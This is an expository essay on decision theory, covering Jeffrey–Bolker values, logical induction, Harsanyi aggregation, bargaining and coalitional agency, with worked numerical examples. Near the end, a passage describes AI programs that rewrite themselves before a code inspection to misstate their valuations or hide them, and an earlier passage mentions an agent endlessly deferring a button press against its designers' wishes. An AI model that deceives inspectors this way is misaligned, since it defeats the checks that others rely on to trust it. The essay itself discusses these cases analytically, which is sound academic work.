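Jeffrey set out his alternative in 1965, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker gave it axioms soon afterwards. In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) compares it with Savage's theory, which assigns probabilities to states of the world and utilities to outcomes.

One of Savage's examples of an outcome is a refreshing swim with friends. But as Broome points out, how much someone wants to swim depends on what they think might happen, such as getting cramp and drowning. The swim's utility therefore already includes judgements about probability. Complete worlds could avoid this problem, but we rarely think about them.

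The Jeffrey–Bolker theory makes no distinction between states and outcomes. It gives both probabilities and values to events, which the agent can combine using "and", "or" and "not". If A and B can't both happen, then

$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)\,V(A) + P(B)\,V(B)}{P(A) + P(B)}.$$

Suppose you think there is a 27% chance that you will swim without getting cramp, which you value at 10, and a 3% chance that you will swim and get cramp, which you value at −20. The value of swimming is then

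$$\frac{0.27 \times 10 + 0.03 \times (-20)}{0.30} = 7.$$

The −20 is itself an average. It might combine a 2.9% chance of cramp without drowning, valued at 0, with a 0.1% chance of drowning, valued at −600. Bolker's axioms assume that every event can be divided further in this way, so no event is a complete world. You can stop dividing whenever you like, and value the swim at 7 without considering cramp.

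Savage's agent also has to rank absurd acts. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory doesn't need such acts, because joining events with "or" doesn't change their probabilities.

We can still infer probabilities from preferences. Suppose A and B are both worth 10, C is worth 0 and has a probability of 0.2, and no two of them can happen together. If A also has a probability of 0.2, "A or C" is worth 5. If B has a probability of only 0.1, "B or C" is worth about 3.3. An agent that prefers "A or C" must therefore think A is more likely than B, and an agent that is indifferent must think they are equally likely. Bolker's impartiality axiom requires this test for equal likelihood to give the same answer whichever third event we use in place of C, as long as that event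 isn't as good as A and B.

An agent's own acts are also events in this theory, which causes a well-known difficulty. Suppose you and your twin are playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. You each get 5 if both are nice and 1 if both are nasty. If only one of you is nasty, that player gets 7 and the other gets 0. You think so alike that there is a 90% chance your twin will do whatever you do. The value of being nice is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and that of being nasty is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But your choice doesn't affect your twin's, and whatever your twin does, you get more by being nasty.

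Broome concludes that Jeffrey's theory may be a poor guide to decisions but works well as a theory of value. Learning that you were going to be nice would be good news, because your twin probably would be too. Other philosophers keep Jeffrey's framework for beliefs and values but choose acts by their causal effects, so the problem isn't a reason to go back to scoring complete worlds.

### Valuing the button

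An agent that values events can handle the button without evaluating an endless string. In Demski's example, the agent starts with a probability of 1/4 that it will press the button on the first day, 1/8 on the second, 1/16 on the third, and so on. That leaves a probability of 1/2 that it will never press, so the value of its situation is 0, halfway between 10 and −10. If the first day passes without a press, the probability that it will ever press falls to 1/3 and the value falls to about −3.3. After two days without a press the value is −6, and after ten it is about −9.98. Each update takes only simple arithmetic. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent does it immediately.

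This works because the agent's beliefs are simple. In a harder case from a reviewer of Demski's essay, someone creates a program by flipping coins, and the button gets pressed on day $n$ if the program halts after exactly $n$ steps. We can calculate the probability of a press on any given day. But the probability that the button ever gets pressed is the probability that a random program halts. This number is called Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute it to arbitrary accuracy. The value of the event "the button ever gets pressed" is still 10, but the value of the whole situation can't be computed. Valuing events instead of worlds therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent can compute the values it needs.

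In reply to a similar objection, Demski said that the difficulty comes from requiring the probability of "ever" to equal the sum of the probabilities for the separate days. No agent can check infinitely many of its own beliefs, and the averaging rule combines only two events at a time. But Bolker's theorem also assumes continuity and allows events made by joining infinitely many others with "or", so it isn't clear that his version of the theory avoids the problem.

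### Prices for quantities

Demski's preferred version of the view uses logical induction, in which market prices serve as probabilities for sentences. Logical inductors can also estimate quantities they can't yet compute. A logically uncertain variable is a description that provably picks out exactly one number, even if nobody knows which. Examples include the output of a slow program and "1 if someone ever presses the button, 0 if nobody does".

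For a variable $X$ between 0 and 1, the inductor's expectation on day $n$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X) = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{P}_n(X > i/n).$$

On day 4, for example, the formula uses the prices of four sentences. Suppose that "$X$ is above 0" costs a dollar, "$X$ is above 1/4" costs 80 cents, "$X$ is above 1/2" costs 50 cents, and "$X$ is above 3/4" costs 10 cents. The expectation is a quarter of the total, or 0.6, which is the combined price in dollars of a quarter-share in each of the four sentences. If $X$ turns out to be 0.6, the first three quarter-shares pay 25 cents each, or 75 cents in total. The payout is never less than $X$ dollars, and exceeds it by less than 25 cents. By day 1,000 the gap is less than a tenth of a cent.

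These expectations converge over time. They also come to respect sums, so if $Z$ is provably $X + Y$, the expectation of $Z$ approaches the sum of the other two. This is enough to enforce the averaging rule. Let $U$ be the quantity the agent cares about, and consider a contract that pays $U$ dollars if you swim and nothing otherwise. Its price should be the value of swimming multiplied by its probability, which is 7 × 0.3, or $2.10. (A logical inductor would need the amounts rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.)

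Suppose this contract costs $2.40. A similar contract for swimming without cramp costs $2.70, and one for swimming with cramp costs −$0.60, so the buyer receives 60 cents for taking it. A trader can sell the first contract for $2.40 and buy the other two for a total of $2.10. The payouts cancel whether or not you swim or get cramp, and whatever $U$ turns out to be, so the trader keeps the 30-cent difference. Trades like this push the first price and the sum of the other two toward each other.

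The agent can therefore revise its values as it revises its beliefs, without ever having to finish working out $U$. The price of the swimming contract falls if the agent discovers that cramp is more common than it thought, and rises if it decides after reflection that cramp isn't so bad.

### Different beliefs behind the same preferences

In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, we often can't work out an agent's exact beliefs from its preferences between events alone. Suppose one agent thinks good news and bad news are equally likely, and values them at 1 and −1. Another gives good news a probability of 3/4 and a value of 2/3, and bad news a probability of 1/4 and a value of −2. The expected value is 0 for both agents. With the right probabilities for more detailed events, they rank every event the same way.

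In general, if we set the value of a certain event to 0, we can replace $P$ and $V$ with

$$P'(A) = P(A)\,\bigl(1 + cV(A)\bigr), \qquad V'(A) = \frac{aV(A)}{1 + cV(A)},$$

where $a$ is positive and $1 + cV(A)$ is positive for every event. The example uses $a = 1$ and $c = 1/2$. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, explains this geometrically. Impartial preferences correspond to a two-dimensional space of measures, which contains both the probabilities and the products of probability and value. Different pairs of measures from the same space can represent the same preferences.

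Savage's theory gives unique probabilities because it requires more information, including preferences between gambles that the agent thinks are impossible. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory gives unique probabilities if values have no upper or lower limit, or if the agent also tells us which events it thinks are more likely. The lack of unique probabilities in other cases is a serious problem for anyone who wants to define belief in terms of preference, but it matters much less for a market, where the price of each sentence gives its probability directly. Once those probabilities are fixed, $c$ must be 0 unless the agent values everything equally, so only the scale of the values can still vary.

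### Is there still a utility function?

Demski's title is stronger than his argument supports, as he acknowledged in reply to a commenter. He said he had shown only that one particular view that includes utility functions has a plausible and perhaps more useful alternative.

A utility function over worlds, together with probabilities, gives every event an expected value. Demski had heard that a utility function over worlds can also be derived from the values of events, but only by a nonconstructive method, which he hadn't been able to find. He expects that some computable values for events don't correspond to any computable utility function over worlds, though he says he hasn't shown this in detail.

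The commenter suggested giving the utility function just two inputs, "pressed" and "never pressed". The function is then trivial to compute, and the difficulty lies entirely in the probabilities. Demski objected that the agent doesn't observe either input directly, since on a given day it sees only whether someone has pressed the button yet. One could instead add a digit to the start of each string, with 1 meaning that someone eventually presses the button, but then a 1 followed by endless zeros would describe no possible world.

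Logical induction doesn't entirely remove the utility function either. In the limit, the expectation of $U$ is its average over all the complete, consistent ways of labelling sentences true or false. An observer could therefore still describe $U$ as a function of complete worlds, even though the agent never evaluates a complete world. Demski's account can describe how an agent thinks without a utility function, but when it describes what the agent prefers, it mostly just changes what the function applies to. The standard Jeffrey–Bolker axioms also still require the agent to rank every pair of events, so they don't apply to the pizza agent that can't choose between pepperoni and mushroom.

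### What settles a bet on value

The trader who bought and sold swimming contracts made a profit without anyone finding out what $U$ was. But trades like that only keep an agent's values consistent with one another, so one agent can value swimming at 7 and another at −7, and both can be coherent.

Bets on the digits of pi improve a market's beliefs because a proof eventually settles each one. Pressing the button would settle a bet on whether it is ever pressed, but if nobody presses it, there may never be a proof to settle the bet. Demski points out that when waiting has some real benefit, an agent using logical induction could put off pressing the button forever while coherently believing that it would eventually press it. He notes that the designers of such a system might still object strongly, and he treats how to give it useful feedback as an unsolved problem.

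"Someone presses the button" has a definite meaning, but nobody has a formula for how good a life or a society is. The market could trade in a symbol $U$, constrained only to be a number between 0 and 1, but its prices would then depend heavily on the traders' starting wealth. A commenter proposed running one market for probabilities and another for the product of probability and value, but conceded that settling the second would be somewhat circular, because it would depend on what the agent eventually decides.

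Demski himself proposes letting many kinds of feedback into the market, including people's abstract judgements about value, and making everything as coherent as possible. For the button, the feedback might come from a person who looks at the agent's behaviour and tells it to press the button now. Such judgements could be added to the list of proved sentences, but a logical inductor never removes anything from that list, and people often change their minds about what is good. Paying traders according to later judgements would allow for these changes, but traders would then profit by predicting what the judges will say, even when they think the judges are wrong.

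## The case for merging into a single utility maximiser

In the models so far, the subagents, traders and bidders stay separate. Defenders of the utility function argue that capable agents would have good reason to merge into one agent that maximises a single combined utility function. Agents that can make binding agreements can often all do better by merging.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi considered a group whose members all obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The group also has preferences of its own, over the same lotteries and with the same probabilities, and these obey the axioms too. The only link between the members' preferences and the group's is a Pareto condition, named after Vilfredo Pareto: if every member finds two lotteries equally good, so does the group.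 Harsanyi proved that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, plus a constant:

$$U = \sum_i a_i U_i + c.$$

So far the weights $a_i$ could be negative, as when a group wants something because one member dislikes it. Stronger Pareto conditions rule this out, as Pivato explains in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. If the group finds a lottery at least as good as another whenever every member does, no weight is negative. If it also prefers a lottery whenever one member prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative, every weight is positive.

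Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs little more than fruit. In a version of their example, Ann and Ben both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each gives a banana 1 and a coconut 0. Ann gives an apple 0.6, and Ben gives a strawberry 0.5. Compare two coin tosses:

- Heads gives Ann an apple and Ben a strawberry. Tails gives them both coconuts.
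- Heads gives Ann an apple and Ben a coconut. Tails gives Ann a coconut and Ben a strawberry.

Both coin tosses give Ann an even chance of an apple and Ben an even chance of a strawberry. Neither of them prefers one toss to the other, so the group must be indifferent too. So if the group gives two coconuts a utility of 0, its utility for "apple and strawberry" must equal the sum of its utilities for "apple and coconut" and "coconut and strawberry".

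Only Ann has anything at stake in "apple and coconut". She finds an apple exactly as good as a 60% chance of a banana, so the group must value her apple 0.6 times as much as her banana. Suppose it values Ann's banana at 0.4 and Ben's at 0.6. These values, which the group puts on each member getting their favourite fruit, are the weights, so "apple and strawberry" is worth 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.54.

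The comparison between the coin tosses rules out a preference for equality. In the second toss, one person always gets a coconut while the other gets something better. A group that disliked this inequality would prefer the first toss, even though neither Ann nor Ben does.

The theorem doesn't specify the weights, but it shows that any group that meets the conditions has already chosen an exchange rate between its members' utilities. Nascimento (2025) proved in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if a group violates the Pareto conditions by no more than a given amount, its utility function is within half that amount of some weighted sum of its members' utilities.

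However, the theorem assumes too much to justify merging. A veto committee has incomplete preferences, so it doesn't obey the axioms that Harsanyi requires of the group. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extended the theorem to incomplete preferences in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*. They obtained a set of weighted sums instead of a single one, so a committee needs some other reason to settle on one set of weights.

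### The Pareto frontier

Subagents might have a reason to merge if they would otherwise waste something. Suppose two subagents are choosing a policy, which is a complete plan for responding to whatever they observe. If another policy would be better for one and no worse for the other, they have no reason to reject it. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no such improvement exists, and the set of these policies is called the Pareto frontier.

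Say that policy A gives the first subagent an expected utility of 10 and the second 2, policy B gives them 8 each, and policy C gives them 2 and 10. The subagents can also toss a coin to choose a policy. A fair toss between A and B gives them 9 and 5, so they would never choose a policy that gives them 9 and 4.

If we plot the two expected utilities on a graph, coin tosses of every possible bias fill in the gaps between the policies. The resulting region is convex, which means that it has no dents. At any point on its frontier, we can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it, and the slope of the line gives a pair of weights. Every Pareto-optimal policy $\pi$ therefore maximises

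$$w_1 V_1(\pi) + w_2 V_2(\pi)$$

for some weights that are not negative and add up to 1, where $V_1(\pi)$ and $V_2(\pi)$ are the two subagents' expected utilities. Policy B does this with equal weights, since it totals 16 and the others total 12. Policy A does it if the first subagent has at least three times the second's weight.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, prove this for two parties designing a machine to act for both of them. Unlike Harsanyi's theorem, their result assumes nothing about the group's preferences. The forum post *A fungibility theorem* applies similar reasoning to one person with several values, and claims that this gives the person a reason to maximise a weighted sum, whereas the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem only describes those who already obey its axioms.

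The weights don't always determine which policy the subagents agreed on. If the subagents settle on the coin toss that gives them 9 and 5, the matching weights are 3 to 1, but A, B and every coin toss between them score equally well on those weights. The subagents would have to toss the coin themselves and then build a maximiser that follows the winning policy. The same problem arises when two agents divide a cake and each one's utility is proportional to its share, because any weights that allow a split make every division score equally well. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, suggests adjusting the utility functions very slightly so that the frontier becomes curved, which removes the ties.

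The frontier also doesn't determine which point the subagents should choose. Giving the first subagent everything it wants is Pareto-optimal, but the second would rather have no deal. The argument does establish that a single maximiser could carry out whichever efficient deal they reach.

### Side payments and promises

The AI researcher Nate Soares used this kind of reasoning against Wentworth, who had argued that markets don't behave like agents. Suppose Alice and Bob's market receives two offers. The first would take one pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms. The second would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob. Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained two peppers and Bob would have lost nothing.

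Soares replied that agents who want peppers won't let this happen. They will accept both offers, Alice will hand Bob a pepper, and each will finish one pepper ahead. If the rules forbid side payments, they can make a promise in advance. Suppose Alice and Bob know that the market is equally likely to receive an offer that gains Alice a million dollars and loses Bob one dollar, or the reverse. Each would veto the offer that costs them a dollar. But if they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain about half a million dollars.

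Soares accepts that the utility functions alone can't determine the terms of such deals, because they have no common scale. The agents also need to know what each considers fair. He adds that the merged agent's preferences would cover who gets what as well as the total. An extra 25,000 peppers for Alice would then be a different outcome from an extra 25,000 for Bob, and some of what looked like hidden state in the pepper market would be part of the outcome.

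Wentworth conceded much of this but pointed out that it wouldn't cause the pancreas and the thalamus to start trading energy with each other. Soares agreed that many existing systems are better at avoiding money pumps than at collecting sure gains, but his claim is about what capable agents would do. Wentworth later worked on a contract that a committee could use to complete its own preferences.

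Under some conditions, a market does much of this without anyone designing a merged agent. In 1960, Takashi Negishi showed that the outcome of a competitive market maximises a weighted sum of the traders' utilities, given standard assumptions such as diminishing returns. Suppose an extra dollar, spent on anything they buy, adds 2 to Erin's utility and 1 to Frank's. If Frank's utility has twice the weight of Erin's, a dollar's worth of any good adds the same amount to the weighted sum whoever gets it, so moving goods between them can't increase the sum. An extra dollar usually adds less to a rich trader's utility, so rich traders usually get larger weights. If everyone's utility is the logarithm of wealth, the weights are proportional to wealth.

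In 1982, George Constantinides extended this idea to complete financial markets, where people can trade a separate claim for each possible state of the world that pays a dollar if that state occurs, such as a dollar if it rains on Friday. If the traders agree about the probabilities, asset prices are the same as if a single representative agent owned everything. The agent's utility for any total is the largest weighted sum of the traders' utilities that can be reached by dividing that total among them. Unlike Gorman's condition, this doesn't require everyone to spend an extra dollar in the same way, but the weights depend on how wealth was divided at the start. Alice and Bob's market wasn't complete, because they couldn't insure each other against the outsider's offers.

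### When the subagents disagree about facts

Harsanyi and Constantinides both assumed that everyone agrees about the probabilities. Suppose instead that Carol gives an event a probability of 0.8 and Dan gives it 0.4, as in the Kelly market. There are two prizes. One is worth 1 to Carol and nothing to Dan, and the other is worth 1 to Dan and nothing to Carol. If their utilities have equal weights of 0.5, and each uses their own probabilities, the weighted sum assigns these values to four possible bets:

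| | Pays if the event happens | Pays if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Carol's prize | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Dan's prize | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 |

No single agent with one probability for the event and one utility for each prize could have these values. The bets on Carol's prize have values in the ratio 4 to 1, which requires a probability of 0.8, but the bets on Dan's prize have values in the ratio 2 to 3, which requires 0.4. Changing the weights doesn't help unless one of them is zero, which makes either Carol or Dan a dictator.

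Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved a general result of this kind for members and groups that obey Savage's axioms. Under weak Pareto conditions and some technical assumptions, the group's preferences must be those of a dictator. Under the strong Pareto condition, there is no solution. An earlier version, Mongin (1993), explains the main technical assumption, which is roughly that no member's probabilities (or utilities) are a mixture of the others'. The exceptions it gives to the second result are cases where the members have identical probabilities or identical utilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, had already found a related impossibility.

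One response is to weaken the Pareto condition. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, illustrates this with two gentlemen considering a duel. Each is 85% sure that he would win, which he values at 1. The first values his own defeat at −5, and the reckless second man values his at 0. Not fighting is worth 0 to both. The duel's expected utility is therefore 0.1 for the first man and 0.85 for the second, so both want to fight. Averaging their beliefs gives each man an even chance of winning. Averaging their utilities gives a value of 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. With both averages, the duel's expected utility for the group is −0.75, so the group prefers not to fight.

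Mongin later called such agreement spurious, because it depends on conflicting beliefs. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore applied the Pareto condition only to choices where the members agree on the relevant probabilities, and they proved that the group's utilities and probabilities must then both be weighted averages of the members'. But Dietrich points out that averaged beliefs don't follow Bayes' rule. In his full example, the second gentleman might have a better weapon. When both men learn that he doesn't, the first man's estimate of his own chance of winning the duel rises to 94% and his opponent's estimate of it rises to 50%, for an average of 72%. Applying Bayes' rule to the group's original averages instead gives 83%.

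Dietrich proves that the group can avoid this conflict by combining utilities with a weighted sum and probabilities with a weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that they add up to 1. With equal weights, the group then gives the first man about an 80% chance whether it combines the beliefs before or after the news. This group is a single maximiser in the fullest sense, but neither gentleman would choose to let it decide for him, because it starts by refusing a duel that they both want. Soares's argument relies on what the subagents themselves expect to gain, so it requires the full Pareto condition.

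### Weights that follow the evidence

Critch's theorem keeps the full condition and lets the weights change. It assumes that the parties choose a policy in advance, know each other's beliefs, and still disagree. After the machine has made observations $o$, a Pareto-optimal policy must choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$w_1\,\mathbb{P}_1(o)\,\mathbb{E}_1[U_1\mid o,a] + w_2\,\mathbb{P}_2(o)\,\mathbb{E}_2[U_2\mid o,a].$$

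The machine uses each party's own beliefs to judge what is good for that party. It also multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the machine has observed. (When earlier actions could have affected the observations, it uses the probability given those actions.)

If Carol and Dan start with equal weights and the event happens, their new weights are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.4, or 2 to 1. If it doesn't happen, they are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.2 to 0.5 × 0.6, or 1 to 3. Suppose the machine has 120 dollars to divide, and each party's utility is the logarithm of what they receive. The machine then divides the money as the Kelly market did, giving Carol 80 dollars if the event happens and 30 if it doesn't, and Dan the rest. By their own probabilities, both prefer this to 60 dollars each.

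The proof treats the initial weights as the probabilities of an imaginary coin toss at the start. The hidden result determines whether the world works as Carol believes and the machine should serve her, or the world works as Dan believes and the machine should serve him. The best policy for this imaginary problem is also best for the weighted sum. The machine can't see the coin, so it uses Bayes' rule to work out which way it probably landed. If the parties have the same beliefs, the machine learns nothing about the coin from its observations, so the weights stay fixed and Harsanyi's formula applies.

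Fixed weights can leave people with lower expected utility even when their disagreement seems irrelevant. In an example from Critch and Russell, a robot divides a cake between two people who don't care what colour it is. One is 90% sure it will be red, and the other is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each person has an expected utility of 27, compared with 20 for splitting it, and no fixed weights can achieve this.

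### One utility function or several?

At any moment, Critch's machine maximises a single weighted sum. Someone who compared its choices before and after the event would think its tastes had shifted towards Carol's, although neither Carol's tastes nor Dan's had changed. Nobody can use this shift to run a money pump that leaves both parties worse off by their original expectations, because the shift is part of a plan they couldn't jointly improve on.

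We can also see the machine as having a fixed utility function that depends on the state of the world. Dividing the values in the table by the average probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, gives one such function. Carol's prize is worth 2/3 if the event happens and 1/4 if it doesn't, while Dan's is worth 1/3 if it happens and 3/4 if it doesn't. An agent with these utilities, and a probability of 0.6 for the event, values all four bets correctly.

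Mongin shows in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* that the impossibility disappears once utilities can depend on the state in this way. But the agent's preferences then no longer determine its probabilities. For example, a probability of 0.5, with utilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for Carol's prize and 0.4 and 0.6 for Dan's, produces the same choices. Mongin also shows that a form of the impossibility returns under a stricter theory that does determine the probabilities, although this result needs stronger technical assumptions. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* likewise finds that two agents can reach a compromise of this stricter kind only under very restrictive conditions.

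The machine could also treat the imaginary coin as real. It would then have one utility function and one set of probabilities, but it would be uncertain which party's values are correct, and would treat a party's accurate predictions as evidence for that party's values. Critch calls the coin a fiction that ties what is true to what ought to happen. He suggests that if a person's mind worked this way, a shift in the weights might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question.

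Defenders of the utility function can reasonably choose the state-dependent description, since it gives them a single function that never changes. But that function has to depend on evidence that nobody cares about for its own sake, such as the colour of a cake. If we looked only at who wants what, the machine's choices would still seem path-dependent. Merging removes the subagents' vetoes, but when they disagree about facts, the hidden state remains as a set of weights. The parties must also be unable to back out, because once the event has happened, Dan would want his old weight back.

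### What the subagents won't reveal

Whoever builds the merged agent has to find out what the subagents believe and want, and the subagents may have reasons to lie. Critch notes that one party could exaggerate how well it would do without a deal, or how much the merged agent's decisions affect it.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private information can make waste unavoidable. Suppose a seller owns an object that a buyer might want. Each knows their own valuation and thinks the other's is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $1. Ideally, they would trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies that no incentive-compatible procedure (one in which honest reports serve each trader best) can guarantee that outcome if either trader can walk away and nobody else puts in money.

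One procedure charges the buyer the seller's stated valuation and pays the seller the buyer's. Neither trader has a reason to lie, because their report doesn't affect their own price. But if the seller says 30 cents and the buyer says 70, the buyer pays 30 and the seller receives 70, so an outsider has to supply the other 40. The subsidy averages a sixth of a dollar, counting the occasions when they don't trade. No other honest procedure that makes every worthwhile trade needs a smaller subsidy, because traders who expect to gain nothing would refuse to pay a fee towards it. Without a subsidy, the traders do best by trading only when the buyer's valuation is at least 25 cents higher than the seller's, which captures about 84% of the possible gains.

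Capable subagents might therefore pass up gains that Soares expects them to collect. They can do better if they commit before learning their own valuations. At that stage, each expects to gain a sixth of a dollar from the subsidised procedure, so each would pay a fee of a twelfth of a dollar, and together the fees cover the average subsidy.

Some writers on AI reply that programs could escape the theorem by inspecting each other's code. Each could agree to reveal its valuation only if the other did the same, and they could then trade at any price between the two valuations. To prove its code is genuine, a program could let the other party watch a successor being built to run that code, and then hand its resources to the successor.

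This is most plausible for programs that contain an explicit utility function. A valuation is much harder to read from the inner workings of a neural network. A program that expects an inspection can also change itself beforehand. A seller that values an object at 30 cents could rewrite itself to value it at 60, and the inspection would confirm the higher figure. The buyer could insist on bargaining over the seller's original valuation, using records of the seller's training and past behaviour. But a seller as capable as the buyer might have learned to hide its valuation long before they met.

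## Coalitions that bargain over how to decide

Subagents that merge into a single maximiser have to negotiate how much weight it gives each of their goals, while each has a reason to lie, and then keep to the deal when it turns out badly for them. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that these difficulties show a flaw in modelling a group as a single maximiser. In his alternative, which he calls coalitional agency, the subagents stay separate and agree on a procedure for making decisions.

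Ngo gives two reasons for bargaining over procedures. Subagents can't foresee every situation they will face, so they can't agree on a complete policy in advance. Also, one subagent can usually learn another's utilities only by asking, and the other may lie. A procedure such as "you decide about food and I decide about travel" covers cases that neither side has thought of, and it doesn't require either to reveal a utility function.

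### Dividing ten cakes

In Ngo's main example, Alice and Bob each have a utility proportional to how much cake they get. Say there are ten cakes. If a merged agent gives Alice's utility a weight of $w$ and gives her $x$ cakes, the division scores

$$wx + (1-w)(10-x).$$

If $w$ is more than 1/2, each extra cake for Alice raises the score, so she gets all ten. If $w$ is less than 1/2, Bob does. At exactly 1/2, every division scores 5, so the merged agent is indifferent, and an outsider could get it to give Alice everything by offering it a tiny reward.

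Alice and Bob could toss a coin for the cakes, so that each expects five. But a single maximiser can't strictly prefer the toss to both of its possible results, because the toss's expected utility is the average of the two results' utilities. Once the coin has landed, the loser also gains nothing by keeping the deal.

A commenter objected that Ngo hadn't taken linear utility seriously. If every cake is worth the same to Alice, she doesn't mind risk. Suppose the pair's daily budget buys 12 cakes for whoever is cheaper to supply that day or 10 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one. If they split the budget evenly every day, each averages 5.5 cakes a day. If they spend it all on whoever is cheaper, as a maximiser that weights them equally would, each averages 6, so both prefer this in advance.

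The commenter added that with diminishing returns, the merged agent splits the cakes. If each person's utility is the logarithm of the number of cakes they get, Alice gets $10w$ cakes. Raising her weight from 0.5 to 0.51 raises her share from 5 cakes to 5.1, so a crumb or a small error in the weights makes little difference.

Ngo agreed with these points but replied that the scheme fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. While negotiating the weights, Alice and Bob can each exaggerate how hard they are to supply. If Bob learns that Alice will always be cheaper to supply from now on, he has a strong reason to quit. Alice's friends might also offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's resources to feeding her.

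The cake example therefore doesn't show that weighted sums divide things badly. The disagreement is about which deals are available. Another commenter repeated the argument that subagents should never settle for a deal that they could both improve on. Ngo answered with the example of a marriage in which each spouse is responsible for some decisions, so their choices sometimes clash. It would be more efficient for one spouse to decide everything while giving full weight to the other's wishes, but few people would trust a spouse with that power. Ngo considers only merged agents that can be built by consulting the existing ones, and he accepts some waste so that the existing agents can trust the result.

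That waste could matter if coalitions have to compete with maximisers that merge easily. One commenter worried that other agents would simplify their goals to join the winning side before they understood what they wanted. Ngo agreed that this is the problem he is trying to solve. He compared it to royal marriages, which could unite countries because the deal only had to satisfy the royals. He thinks merging depends more on having goals that others can easily read than on having a utility function. He is optimistic partly because few agents would want their goals simplified, which gives them a reason to cooperate against the pressure to simplify them, but he has not shown that they would.

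### Preferring a coin toss

Suppose a group has one cake that can't be cut, and is indifferent between giving it to Alice and giving it to Bob. Scott Garrabrant, one of the inventors of logical induction, would let the group strictly prefer tossing a fair coin to decide who gets it, which means giving up the Independence axiom. If each option is mixed with "Bob gets it" by a fair coin toss, the first becomes a fair toss between Alice and Bob, and the second still gives Bob the cake for certain. Independence requires the group to be indifferent between these too, so it can't prefer the fair toss.

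In *Geometric Rationality is Not VNM Rational*, Garrabrant rejects the axiom and proposes a weaker standard that allows such preferences. On Ngo's account of the argument, rational agents should be able to lock in values such as fairness through an earlier agreement, or even one they would have made given the chance.

The weaker standard uses a geometric average. The group works out each member's expected utility, $\mathbb{E}[u_i]$, and then chooses the option with the highest value of

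$$\prod_i \mathbb{E}[u_i]^{\,w_i},$$

where no utility is negative and the weights add up to 1. If the cake is worth 1 to whoever gets it, a fair toss scores $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5}$, or 0.5, and giving it to either person outright scores $\sqrt{1 \times 0}$, or 0. With ten cakes and equal weights, the score is $\sqrt{x(10-x)}$, which is highest when each person gets five. An agent with only one utility function is a special case, because the geometric average of one number is that number.

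The product comes from John Nash's 1950 work on bargaining, which showed that a short list of axioms leads to the deal that maximises the product of the bargainers' gains over what they would get without a deal. *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem* (2017) sets out these axioms. One is "independence of irrelevant alternatives", the condition that removing options the bargainers wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change the deal. This is different from the Independence axiom for lotteries. The paper also shows that adding options can leave one bargainer worse off under Nash's solution. In its example, the two bargainers get 0.7 each with the smaller set of options, but 0.8 and 0.65 with the larger one.

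Kelly bettors also maximise a geometric average, that of their own wealth across possible futures. *Local Memes Against Geometric Rationality* notes that people usually justify the Kelly criterion by its results over many bets, whereas Garrabrant justifies it by fairness. Carol's bets fit the fairness justification. She gave an event a probability of 0.8 and, if we count unspent cash as a bet on both sides, put 80% of her money on it and 20% against it. She thus divided her money between two possible futures in the same way that a merged agent divides cakes between people with logarithmic utilities.

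One commenter thought that geometric averages appeal to us only because people's preferences are roughly logarithmic in most resources, and a single utility function can represent such preferences. Others said a group that prefers the toss may care about fair process. "Bob gets the cake after a fair toss" would then be a better outcome than "Bob gets the cake", and the group wouldn't violate Independence.

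*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler 2024) develops this reply for an arbitrator who has to give an indivisible item to one of two people. A public coin toss might make the loser feel better treated and the winner feel less guilty. It also breaks ties and prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. None of these reasons requires the arbitrator to violate the axioms. Peitler sets these reasons aside by imagining an unbiased arbitrator who tosses the coin in secret, and doubts that we would still give up the axioms for the sake of the toss.

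Peitler's own solution rescales each person's utilities so that failing to reach a deal is worth 0 and their best possible deal is worth 1, then maximises the sum. It satisfies the axioms, but when Alice and Bob divide ten cakes with linear utilities, every division again gets the same score. Anyone who wants a rule that requires five each has to give up either the axioms or the assumption that only the number of cakes matters.

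Giving up Independence also creates a problem after the toss. Suppose Bob wins. Alice now has no chance of getting the cake, so the geometric average is 0, and tossing again would raise it. If each toss uses up a thin slice of cake, a group that reapplies the rule after every toss will keep tossing until no cake is left. To avoid this, the group has to treat the first toss as binding, which makes its choices path-dependent.

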